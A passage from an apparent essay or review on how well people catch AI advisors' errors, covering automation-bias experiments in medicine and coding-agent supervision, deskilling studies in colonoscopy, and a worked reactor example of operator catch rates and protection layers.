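Readers can also miss a cancer because the AI did not mark it. In an eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% unaided but only 39% with the AI. With the AI, readers also looked at these cancers less often and more briefly, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade news report. The researchers deliberately included many AI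 errors in the test, and ten readers is a small sample. Still, the result resembles the earlier finding that people monitoring automation overlook its misses much more often than its false alarms.

Diagnosing a patient from a written case is more open-ended than reading a scan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They worked through six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

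Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on average, and the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. These scores cover all six cases, so if the errors did harm only in the cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. The trial shows that physicians can take such a course and still follow bad advice. It can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it.

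The trial also had no group without advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that in a study of 223 health professionals, accuracy was significantly lower with wrong AI advice than with no advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions another experiment, in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general difficulty with taking advice, although people are less likely to consult a human adviser on every case.

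People can sometimes judge a case but are unwilling to. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which participants could decline to answer a question. Those with access to AI advice almost never did, even though the advice was usually wrong. When nothing depended on their accuracy, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers of their own. Participants who were paid for accuracy consulted the AI less and overrode it more often. An operator who will have to explain a ruined batch also has something at stake, but this may make them more likely to follow the advisor.

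Some experiments have found smaller effects. In Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, correct advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points on average, and wrong advice lowered it by about 5.3. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the advice helped overall. The effects were smaller partly because people often kept their own opinion whatever the AI advised.

### Silent defects in a coding agent's work

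*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reported an experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each supervised an AI agent that wrote the code for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two, it contained a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two, the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem.

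The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was almost as high after failures as after successes, so a manager could not have found the bad programs by asking people how sure they were.

Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily identified the visible failures but give no detection rate. Participants had to get the checks to pass before moving on, so they could hardly have overlooked these failures. The comparison therefore shows how much people benefit from an alarm, but not how observant they would have been without one.

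Participants went beyond the required check of the code in 65 of the 71 tasks, but they often chose the wrong extra step. In one task, the program had to add up gym members' charges and subtract their refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

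In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. In five, the evidence was on the screen but the participant did not recognise what it meant. In the other four, the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Telling participants to pay attention would probably have helped little in most of these cases, because they were already checking and needed a better idea of what to check.

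Programming skill seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Which defect they faced mattered even more. Participants fixed the refund error in 75% of attempts, but only 8% fixed a program that wrongly merged classes when one began just as another ended. An engineer could not use the 39% as a catch rate for another system, or even for the same people with different defects.

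Alertness after a visible failure may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

Participants also improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after seeing how their first three programs had done. Practice may explain part of this, but the feedback probably helped too. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people adjusted their reliance to an advisor's accuracy within a few rounds when they learned the right answers, but that such feedback often comes late outside the laboratory.

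### Rejecting advice that was right

A person could catch all of an advisor's errors by rejecting everything it recommends, so a high catch rate means little unless the person also rarely rejects correct advice.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was right in 75% of trials and people overrode it in 30.5%. About two-thirds of these overrides rejected a correct answer. In 1,000 such trials, the AI would make 250 errors and people would override 97 of them, a catch rate of 39%. They would also override 208 correct answers. Even if every overridden error became a right answer, people and the AI together would get 639 trials right, compared with 750 for the AI alone.

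Berger and colleagues also found that people mostly rejected advice that contradicted their own answer, and were only somewhat more likely to reject it when it was wrong. People kept their answer 80% of the time when they had been right and the AI disagreed, but adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when they had been wrong and it was right. The 80% therefore overstates how well they recognized the AI's mistakes.

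In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists judge chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimates of how likely two kinds of abnormality were. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, measured by agreement with a panel of five specialists. The radiologists had seen its output for 50 example patients beforehand, and few considered the AI inaccurate.

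The radiologists moved their own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. It rose when the AI rated an abnormality as very unlikely and fell when the AI's estimate was in the uncertain middle range. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own judgement. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and thinks disease is fairly likely. The AI, reading the same image, gives a probability of 60%. The radiologist becomes more confident, although both may have reacted to the same shadow. Underweighting alone would only reduce the benefit of the AI's advice, but counting the same evidence twice can make a radiologist less accurate than they would have been without the AI.

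Radiologists were more accurate when they read the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.85, and an ideal combination of its estimates and a radiologist's would have scored 0.88. The radiologists did not achieve this modest gain. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help.

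A physician working with a model can also do worse than the model alone in open-ended diagnosis. For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 for difficult written cases. According to Sánchez's review, the typical physician scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation. It also involved only six cases, all on paper, so the physicians had no chance to notice something about a patient that the model was never told.

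*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, particularly when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices more often followed wrong advice. Experts might therefore catch more errors simply because they distrust all advice. Dratsch and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation. When the suggestion was right, the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time and the inexperienced ones 79.7%. The experts resisted bad suggestions better without rejecting more of the good ones, so they seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad.

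### Do explanations and confidence scores help?

An advisor that explains its advice might be easier to check. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or more images. One group worked alone. The others received from GPT-4 either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

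Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only the model's diagnosis. But they did not override more of the model's errors. They rejected wrong diagnoses about 70% of the time, compared with 69% to 75% for radiologists who saw only the diagnosis. Those who rejected a wrong diagnosis did not necessarily find the right one.

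The step-by-step reasoning seems to have helped in other ways. Radiologists who saw it accepted correct diagnoses at least as often, and GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75%). When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model was either right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect.

Radiologists did much worse with the ranked list, overriding a wrong first choice only 20% to 37% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so people stop thinking of others. Each format had between four and seven wrong diagnoses, not always for the same patients as in the other formats, so these percentages could easily change with other cases. Radiologists in every group were less accurate than the model alone.

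Other experiments give little reason to expect explanations to raise the catch rate:

- In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians saw a model's answer and then its reasoning. When the answer was biased, seeing the reasoning did not reduce its effect on them.
- *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared professional tutors with members of the public. When the AI's label was wrong, tutors who saw only the label were wrong 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. Highlighting the relevant text made no notable difference, and when the AI gave written reasons without highlighting, the tutors were no longer significantly better than the public.
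- Among the expert dermatologists in one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, explanations brought no improvement over advice alone.

Richer displays can even make people catch fewer of an AI's mistakes while making their decisions more accurate overall. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people with the simplest display followed 67.8% of correct advice and overrode 43.8% of wrong advice. With the richest display, they followed 77.4% and overrode 35.4%. The richer display made people more willing to agree with the AI, but no better at telling good advice from bad. Overall accuracy would still rise from about 62% to 67%, because the AI was usually right. A hospital that measured only accuracy would count this as an improvement, even though its staff were catching a smaller share of the AI's mistakes.

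Explanations may not help because they do not always reliably describe what the model did. Sánchez notes that many methods construct an explanation after the prediction, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. Even when such an explanation is convincing, it is weak evidence that the answer is right. When an advisor misses a finding, there is no output to explain.

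A confidence score might instead show people where to focus their effort. After the mammogram experiment, Dratsch suggested displaying the probability of each output, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study had this kind of display, and the AI's uncertain estimates made them less accurate. They seem to have taken an uncertain score as evidence about the patient, when it could have been a warning to look more closely.

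*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports the most encouraging result, from a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. The physicians evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, and a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The trial tested the two aids together, so it can't show which helped. Its summary also gives only the overall score, which could have risen because physicians caught more errors, accepted more good advice, or both.

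The traffic light was based on the average rating of three language models from different families, not on ChatGPT's own confidence. Other models therefore did part of the checking, and the physicians decided what to do about their warnings. This could work well when the models make different mistakes. At the reactor, though, misleading records cause the advisor to recommend more feed when the stirrer slips, and other models trained on the same records might well rate that recommendation green.

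## Do doctors get worse at working without the AI?

Experiments with planted errors test people while the advisor is switched on, so they can't show how months of working with an advisor affect a person's own ability. A doctor who no longer finds things alone has little basis for overriding the advisor. Researchers have mostly studied the question in colonoscopy, where clinics already count what doctors find.

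### Looking for polyps with software

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly pulling the tube out. The doctor is looking mainly for adenomas, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer over several years, and removes most of them on the spot. Doctors miss some that are flat or sit behind a fold.

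Computer-aided detection software, or CADe, analyses live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor decides whether it is one. The software can only mark what the camera shows, so it gives no warning when a doctor pulls back too fast or leaves a fold unopened. A doctor overrides the software by dismissing a false box or finding a polyp the software missed.

The usual measure of a doctor's performance in colonoscopy is the adenoma detection rate, the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards. But the rate also depends heavily on the patients. In the Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), doctors found a polyp of at least 5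 mm in 56% of patients having a check-up after an earlier polyp or cancer, 30% of those with symptoms and 16% of those with inflammatory bowel disease. A clinic's detection rate can therefore change when it starts seeing different patients, even if its doctors have not changed.

### The fall in Poland

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published the best-known result in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. They studied 19 endoscopists who worked at four Polish centres and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced the AI software at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had it, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a summary for American gastroenterologists.

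Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). After statistical adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The number of advanced adenomas (those closest to becoming cancer) per procedure did not change.

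Lenharo presented this study as showing how quickly AI tools can erode people's abilities. Budzyń and two co-authors were more cautious in their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, calling the work "hypothesis-generating" and asking for proper trials to test whether the effect was real.

They were right to be careful, because nobody had randomly assigned doctors to be exposed to AI, and other things changed at the same time. The first period was mostly in autumn and the second mostly in winter, and Sánchez lists seasonal variation and changes in the patient mix among the possible explanations.

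The centres also became much busier. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that doctors did 734 colonoscopies with the software in the second period, in addition to the 648 without it. The total of 1,382 was 74% more than the 795 done in the three months before. Doctors may have hurried because of the extra work, or the extra patients may have been less likely to have adenomas.

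Doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of those 734 colonoscopies with AI. That was three percentage points higher than their rate without the software in the same months, but three points lower than their rate the previous autumn, when they had no software at all. Perhaps the doctors' own searching had deteriorated whether or not they were using the software, and the software made up about half of the loss. Or perhaps the winter's patients had fewer adenomas, and the software helped a little. The numbers fit both explanations, and either three-point gap could be due to chance.

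Budzyń and colleagues also found that detection rates fell more in centres where they had started higher, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news site. This is weak evidence that the software harms the best doctors most, because a centre that happened to have an unusually good autumn would tend to have a more ordinary winter anyway.

### No fall in Norway

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. This trial and the Polish study disagree, although Yuichi Mori co-authored both.

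Six of the doctors were experienced, having each performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies. They found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the software was introduced, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after it was removed. The odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

The other seven doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then dropped to 36.3% without it. They probably kept almost none of the gain, although these averages suggest they kept more than half. Three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, and all three had started with below-average rates. Because the doctors who found more polyps did most of the colonoscopies in that phase, the group's average would still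 have been about 35.8% if every doctor had gone back to their own starting rate. Pedersen and colleagues' statistical model, which accounts for which doctor did each procedure, gave an odds ratio of 1.03.

Pedersen and colleagues also count how many individual doctors "deskilled" or "upskilled". Among the experienced doctors, three had lower rates and three had higher ones. These counts add little evidence, because a doctor's rate over 100 colonoscopies can be off by about nine percentage points in either direction by chance.

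### No decline over three years in Japan

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed doctors at one Japanese hospital for three years. The hospital put the detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms and spread patients equally between the rooms. The doctors, who numbered 53 according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), worked in both kinds of room. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 similar patients examined without it.

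A running score tracked performance, rising when a doctor found adenomas more often than expected and falling when the doctor found them less often. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software arrived kept improving in the rooms without it. Those who had started below 25% showed no significant change there.

An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), called this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. It also acknowledged that the study covered a single centre and that some of the researchers had developed the software. It wrongly described the decline in Poland as occurring especially among less experienced doctors, when everyone in that study was highly experienced.

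Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed a more worrying difference between the two groups in the Japanese data. The figure for high-grade adenomas, which are closest to cancer, was 4.6% in the group without the software and 3.0% in the group with it. For invasive cancers, the figures were 1.8% and 0.7%. They suggested that the software might draw doctors' attention to trivial polyps and away from dangerous ones.

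Okumura's group responded in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the numbers were small. The reply gives 79 high-grade adenomas without the software and 72 with it, and 31 cancers without it and 16 with it. These counts match the percentages if the percentages are shares of all lesions found, but not if they are shares of patients. In that case, the dangerous lesions look rarer in the software group partly because doctors found so many small ones with the software. Per patient, the difference in high-grade adenomas almost disappears. Cancers were still nearly twice as common without the software, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 25.

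The cancers averaged 2 cm across, so they are hard to overlook with or without the AI. Okumura's group therefore thinks it more likely that the patients differed in some way the matching didn't account for. Judging by size alone, that seems right to me for the cancers at least, though a distracted doctor can miss large ones too.

### Can all three results be right?

| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors | Japan |
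|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 53 |
| What counted as a find | Any adenoma | Any polyp of at least 5 mm | Any adenoma |
| When researchers measured unaided work | In the first three months, while doctors used AI on other days | After the clinics had removed the AI | Over three years, while doctors used AI in other rooms |
| Change in unaided detection | Down 6.0 points | Down 1.1 points, could be chance | No decline |

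The two results conflict less than they appear to. The Polish interval runs from 0.53 to 0.89 and the Norwegian one from 0.76 to 1.12, so both studies are compatible with an odds ratio between 0.76 and 0.89. For a doctor who starts at 28%, that would be a fall of roughly two to five percentage points. If the true effect were the same in both countries, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one between the two estimates, 0.69 and 0.93, about 7% of the time.

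The Norwegian trial is decent evidence against a large, lasting loss but very weak evidence against a small one. With just over 1,000 colonoscopies by the experienced group in each phase, the trial had roughly a 90% chance of detecting a six-point fall in that group, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a three-point fall. These estimates are generous because they ignore that only six doctors did all the work.

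The studies also counted different things. The Norwegian measure leaves out polyps smaller than 5 mm, while the Polish one includes adenomas of any size. If doctors who get used to the software mainly become worse at spotting tiny adenomas, only the Polish measure would show it. The unchanged number of advanced adenomas in Poland fits this idea, and the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) notes that many of the extra growths found with the software are tiny adenomas, which fits it too. A loss limited to tiny adenomas would matter less to patients, but nobody has shown that it is limited to them.

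Pedersen and colleagues prefer to explain the difference by timing. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may be real but temporary. The average colonoscopy in the experienced doctors' last phase came about four months after the average one with AI, so the trial could have missed a dip that lasted a few weeks.

The Japanese result does not fit this explanation well, because those doctors also alternated between working with and without the software, and their unaided detection did not decline. Pedersen and colleagues reply that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss. A comparison group that never used the software would have settled whether this happened, but the Japanese study had none.

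The experienced Norwegian doctors may also simply have paid too little attention to the software to become dependent on it. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and some disliked its sound signal. The less experienced doctors did benefit and still did not fall below their starting point, but they were gaining experience throughout, which could have made up for some loss of skill.

### Lost skill or less effort?

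Even if the fall in the Polish doctors' detection rate was real and the software caused it, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had each done thousands of colonoscopies, and they were still doing almost half of their procedures unaided. In the retention experiments, people who stopped practising completely took about six and a half months to lose half of their gains in accuracy. It would be surprising if experts who were still practising, though less often, lost enough skill within three months to cut their detection rate by a fifth.

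Lower effort could cause a decline that quickly. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that continuous exposure to AI can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without it, according to Lenharo. The people who lost their AI assistant and then gave up sooner on fraction problems showed a similar change within a single session.

A third possibility is that the software changes how doctors look at the image. In a letter published alongside the one by van de Sande and colleagues, Levartovsky and Kopylov describe an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the image when the software was on. Levartovsky and Kopylov think doctors start looking for the software's boxes instead of polyps. A doctor who kept this narrower gaze when working without the software would miss more adenomas, even though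 they would still recognise every one they looked at directly.

Van de Sande and colleagues describe the change more favourably, as a reallocation of skill. If the software reliably detects polyps, a doctor might sensibly spend less effort on scanning each frame and more on opening folds so that the camera can capture everything. This could make the doctor and the software perform better together. It becomes a problem when the software is off or misses a polyp, because the doctor then needs to scan closely and has been doing less of it.

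A clinic that wants its doctors to miss fewer adenomas when they work without AI needs to know why they miss them, even though the reason makes no difference to the patient. Doctors who have lost skill need practice, while doctors who are making less effort may need only to know that someone is checking their results.

Researchers could distinguish lost skill from reduced effort by asking doctors to mark every polyp in a set of recorded colonoscopies. Doctors who know they are taking a test will usually try hard. If they score as well as they did before the software arrived but find fewer polyps in the clinic, they still have the skill. An eye tracker could show whether they now search a smaller part of the screen. The speed of recovery would also help distinguish the two, since effort can return in a day and a lost skill usually takes longer.

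### Doctors who learn with the software

Trainees may never acquire the skill. An editorial reported in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warned that the software could be a crutch that hides a trainee's weaknesses until someone takes it away. The editorial also said it was uncertain whether trainees should have the software at all.

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, they looked back at how six endoscopists performed independently after training with or without AI, and concluded that training with it improved the quality of their later colonoscopies. But with only six people, one unusually careful trainee could account for much of the difference, and the researchers had not randomly assigned who trained with AI.

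The less experienced Norwegians had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so they were not complete beginners. Pedersen and colleagues had expected them to keep finding more polyps after the software was gone, as if it had taught them what to look for. The odds ratio was 1.43 with the software and 1.03 without it. The software seems to have helped them only while it was on, although the interval for the second figure, 0.79 to 1.34, is also consistent with a modest lasting gain or loss.

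### Evidence from outside colonoscopy

Radiologists have worked with AI for years, but comparable measurements of how well they work without it are hard to find. Sánchez's October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning found direct evidence on deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The search evidently missed the Norwegian and Japanese studies, so it may have missed others.

Surveys mostly show that clinicians are worried. In an American survey reported by Lenharo, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* (2026) reports a survey that asked lung specialists in several countries similar questions. People's fears are a poor measure of their skills. Professionals may not notice when they lose skills, as the case of the airline pilots who overrated their own flying suggests.

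### A trial that could settle it

Many trials of the software randomly assign patients to be treated with or without it, but the same doctors treat both groups. If using the software makes doctors worse at treating patients without it, these trials will overstate its benefit, as Budzyń and his co-authors point out. In Poland, comparing patients treated with and without the software in the second period would show a three-point benefit, even though doctors using it did no better than they had before it arrived.

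Researchers can avoid this by assigning whole clinics to work with or without the software. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in which the American veterans' health service equipped randomly selected facilities with computer-aided detection software. Adenoma detection rose by 4 percentage points at facilities that adopted the software and fell slightly at those without it, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network*. So doctors getting worse without the software probably doesn't explain all of its benefit. But the comparison doesn't show how well doctors at the equipped facilities would now do on their own.

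To find out, the health service could switch the software off at a random half of the equipped facilities for two months and compare their doctors with those who had never had it, so that both groups work unaided in the same season. Finding a six-point difference in detection with 80% probability would take about 800 colonoscopies in each group, and a three-point difference about 3,400. In practice, the study would need more because one doctor's results tend to resemble each other. Researchers would have to count advanced adenomas separately from tiny ones and check whether detection recovered between the first week and the last.

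If the software helps patients, some would be worse off without it during those two months. But clinics already have outages and rooms without the equipment, and they have no reliable figure for how well their doctors perform in those conditions.

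## How much protection does the person add as the advisor improves?

When an advisor improves, the operator may catch a smaller share of the errors it still makes. The operator may check less or have lost some skill, and rare errors are easier to miss. The reactor ends up safer only if the advisor's errors fall by enough to make up for the operator's lower catch rate. The reactor numbers below are invented only to show how these quantities interact.

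### Counting the wrong decisions

Suppose a share *e* of the advisor's recommended feed rates are wrong. The operator catches a share *c* of these, so a share *e*(1 − *c*) of all recommendations are errors that get through. The other 1 − *e* are correct, but the operator wrongfully overrides a share *w* of them. If overriding a wrong rate always gives a right one, and overriding a right rate always gives a wrong one, the share of final decisions that are wrong is

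*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*.

This example assumes at first that *w* is zero. An advisor that is wrong 1% of the time makes 100 errors in 10,000 recommendations. An operator who catches 80% of them lets 20 through. The plant then installs an advisor that is wrong only 0.1% of the time. The operator now hardly ever sees an error and catches only 20% of them, so 8 of the 10 errors get through.

The plant is safer, with 8 wrong decisions instead of 20, but the operator contributes much less. Safety engineers describe a barrier by its risk reduction factor, which here is 1/(1 − *c*). The operator's factor has fallen from 5 to 1.25. An engineer who kept using the factor measured with the old advisor would predict 2 wrong decisions instead of 8.

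At worst, the operator stops catching errors altogether, and five times as many get through in this example. An advisor that makes a tenth as many errors would therefore still be an improvement. But if the new advisor only halves the error rate, to 0.5%, the plant becomes less safe once the catch rate falls below 60%. This gives some support to Wiener and Curry's guess that moderately reliable equipment could be the most dangerous, but whether they are right depends on how steeply catch rates fall, which nobody has measured well.

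The plant may also use the advisor more often as the advisor improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. The paper also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, who found that employers must pay supervisors more to stay vigilant as an AI becomes more accurate.

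### When overrides do more harm than good

Now suppose that the operator also wrongfully overrides one correct recommendation in 1,000, so *w* is 0.1%.

| Per 10,000 recommendations | Old advisor | Improved advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor's errors | 100 | 10 |
| Errors the operator catches | 80 | 2 |
| Errors that get through | 20 | 8 |
| Wrongful overrides | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong decisions with the operator | 30 | 18 |
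| Wrong decisions without the operator | 100 | 10 |

The operator made the old system much better but makes the improved one worse. They reduce the number of wrong decisions only if

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*w*,

which means that more than half of their overrides have to be justified. With the old advisor, the operator could wrongfully override about 0.8% of correct recommendations before doing more harm than good. With the improved advisor the limit is 0.02%, or one in 5,000. If the advisor were perfect, every remaining wrong decision would be the operator's.

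This count treats all wrong decisions as equally bad, which they usually aren't. A missed error might burst the tank, while an operator who cuts the feed unnecessarily only slows the batch. With the improved advisor, the operator catches 2 errors but makes 10 wrongful overrides, so having an operator still reduces total harm if the average error they catch would have done more than five times as much harm as the average wrongful override. That is likely if they mostly override by lowering the feed, but less likely if they are behind schedule and raise it.

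### When the advisor is down or out of its range

So far the example has assumed that the advisor is always available. Suppose instead that it is down for 1% of decisions and the operator has to choose the feed rate alone. An operator in good practice gets 5% of these decisions wrong, but one who has worked with the improved advisor for several years gets 20% wrong.

Leaving out wrongful overrides again, the plant with the old advisor makes about 25 wrong decisions in 10,000, 20 while the advisor is working and 5 while it is down. With the improved advisor, the plant makes about 28, 8 while the advisor is working and 20 while it is down. Although the advisor is ten times better, the plant is slightly worse off. If the advisor were down for only 0.1% of decisions, the plant would make about 10 wrong decisions with the improved advisor and 20 or 21 with the old one.

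An advisor can also keep running in conditions it was not trained for. Perhaps the plant has changed supplier and the new ingredient reacts more slowly, so 30% of the recommended rates are now wrong. The operator doesn't know this and still catches only 20% of the errors, so 24 errors get through in every 100 recommendations. If the advisor had crashed instead, the out-of-practice operator would have made 20 wrong decisions alone. The operator would probably become suspicious after a while, but the first few batches would be at risk.

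### Why a careful organisation might let skills decline

Gan and Gan built an economic model in which staff and an automated checker look for errors in someone else's work. Staff lose part of their skill every period unless the organisation pays for practice and training. The organisation chooses how much to spend by weighing the cost against the expected harm from missed errors.

The model combines three sources of evidence: what untrained people would notice, what skilled staff add, and what the checker adds. It measures how well they can together tell wrong work from right work by a quantity called *d*′, with

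*d*′² = 0.25 + *K* + *G*,

where 0.25 is the contribution of untrained people, *K* is the staff's skill and *G* is the checker's contribution. A higher *d*′ means that they detect more errors for the same rate of false alarms, which the main example fixes at 5%.

Skill improves detection less when the checker is better. With the weakest checker in the example (*G* = 2.25), raising skill from 0.48 to 5.12 increases detection from 53% to 87%. With the best checker (*G* = 16), the same change increases it only from 99.3% to 99.9%. The organisation therefore spends less on skill when it has a better checker.

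| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Staff skill (*K*) | Errors detected while the checker works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The gap is largest when the checker first fails, because the organisation starts rebuilding skill immediately. Skill declines in the model even though nobody is complacent. The organisation foresees the loss and bears all the harm from its errors, but accepts the loss because this is cheaper on average. Over a long history that includes interruptions, it misses 8.8% of errors with the best checker and 15.0% with the weakest. During interruptions alone, it misses 41.3% with the best and 23.0% with the weakest. An organisation that bears only 30% of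 the harm keeps even less skill. With the intermediate checker, it detects 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for an organisation that bears all the harm.

A regulator might care more about how well the organisation detects errors when the checker fails than about its average performance. Gan and Gan calculate that requiring it to be able to detect at least half of all errors during any such failure would add no cost with the two weaker checkers, but would raise costs by about 15% with the best one. Promising to retrain people after a failure is not enough. If staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to help, they need to start with 37% more skill than the minimum. The organisation could also tolerate more false alarms while the checker is down. With the best checker, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% would increase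 the share of errors initially detected from 21.5% to 50.6%, but would also lead to many more wrongful overrides.

These percentages come from a simulation whose parameters Gan and Gan chose for illustration. For example, staff lose 15% of their skill per period, and the checker is down 20% of the time, which is a high rate. The model assumes that people and the checker provide independent evidence, that everyone knows when the checker has failed, and that errors are no more common at those times. It leaves out automation bias and situation awareness. The central result also requires that skill adds less as the checker improves. Gan and Gan show that skill can instead add more when the limit on false alarms is very strict and detection is poor. The same might happen with a tool that shows experts where to look and so makes their judgement more valuable. The model gives a good reason to expect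 skill to decline even in a well-run organisation, but no estimate of how much it will decline in a real one.

### How much credit safety engineers give an operator

Process plants often use a method called layer of protection analysis. Engineers estimate how often a dangerous situation will arise and multiply that frequency by the probability that each independent layer of protection fails. If the reactor gets a dangerous overfeed once in 10 years, the operator fails to stop it one time in 10, and the high-temperature trip fails one time in 100, they expect a runaway once in 10,000 years.

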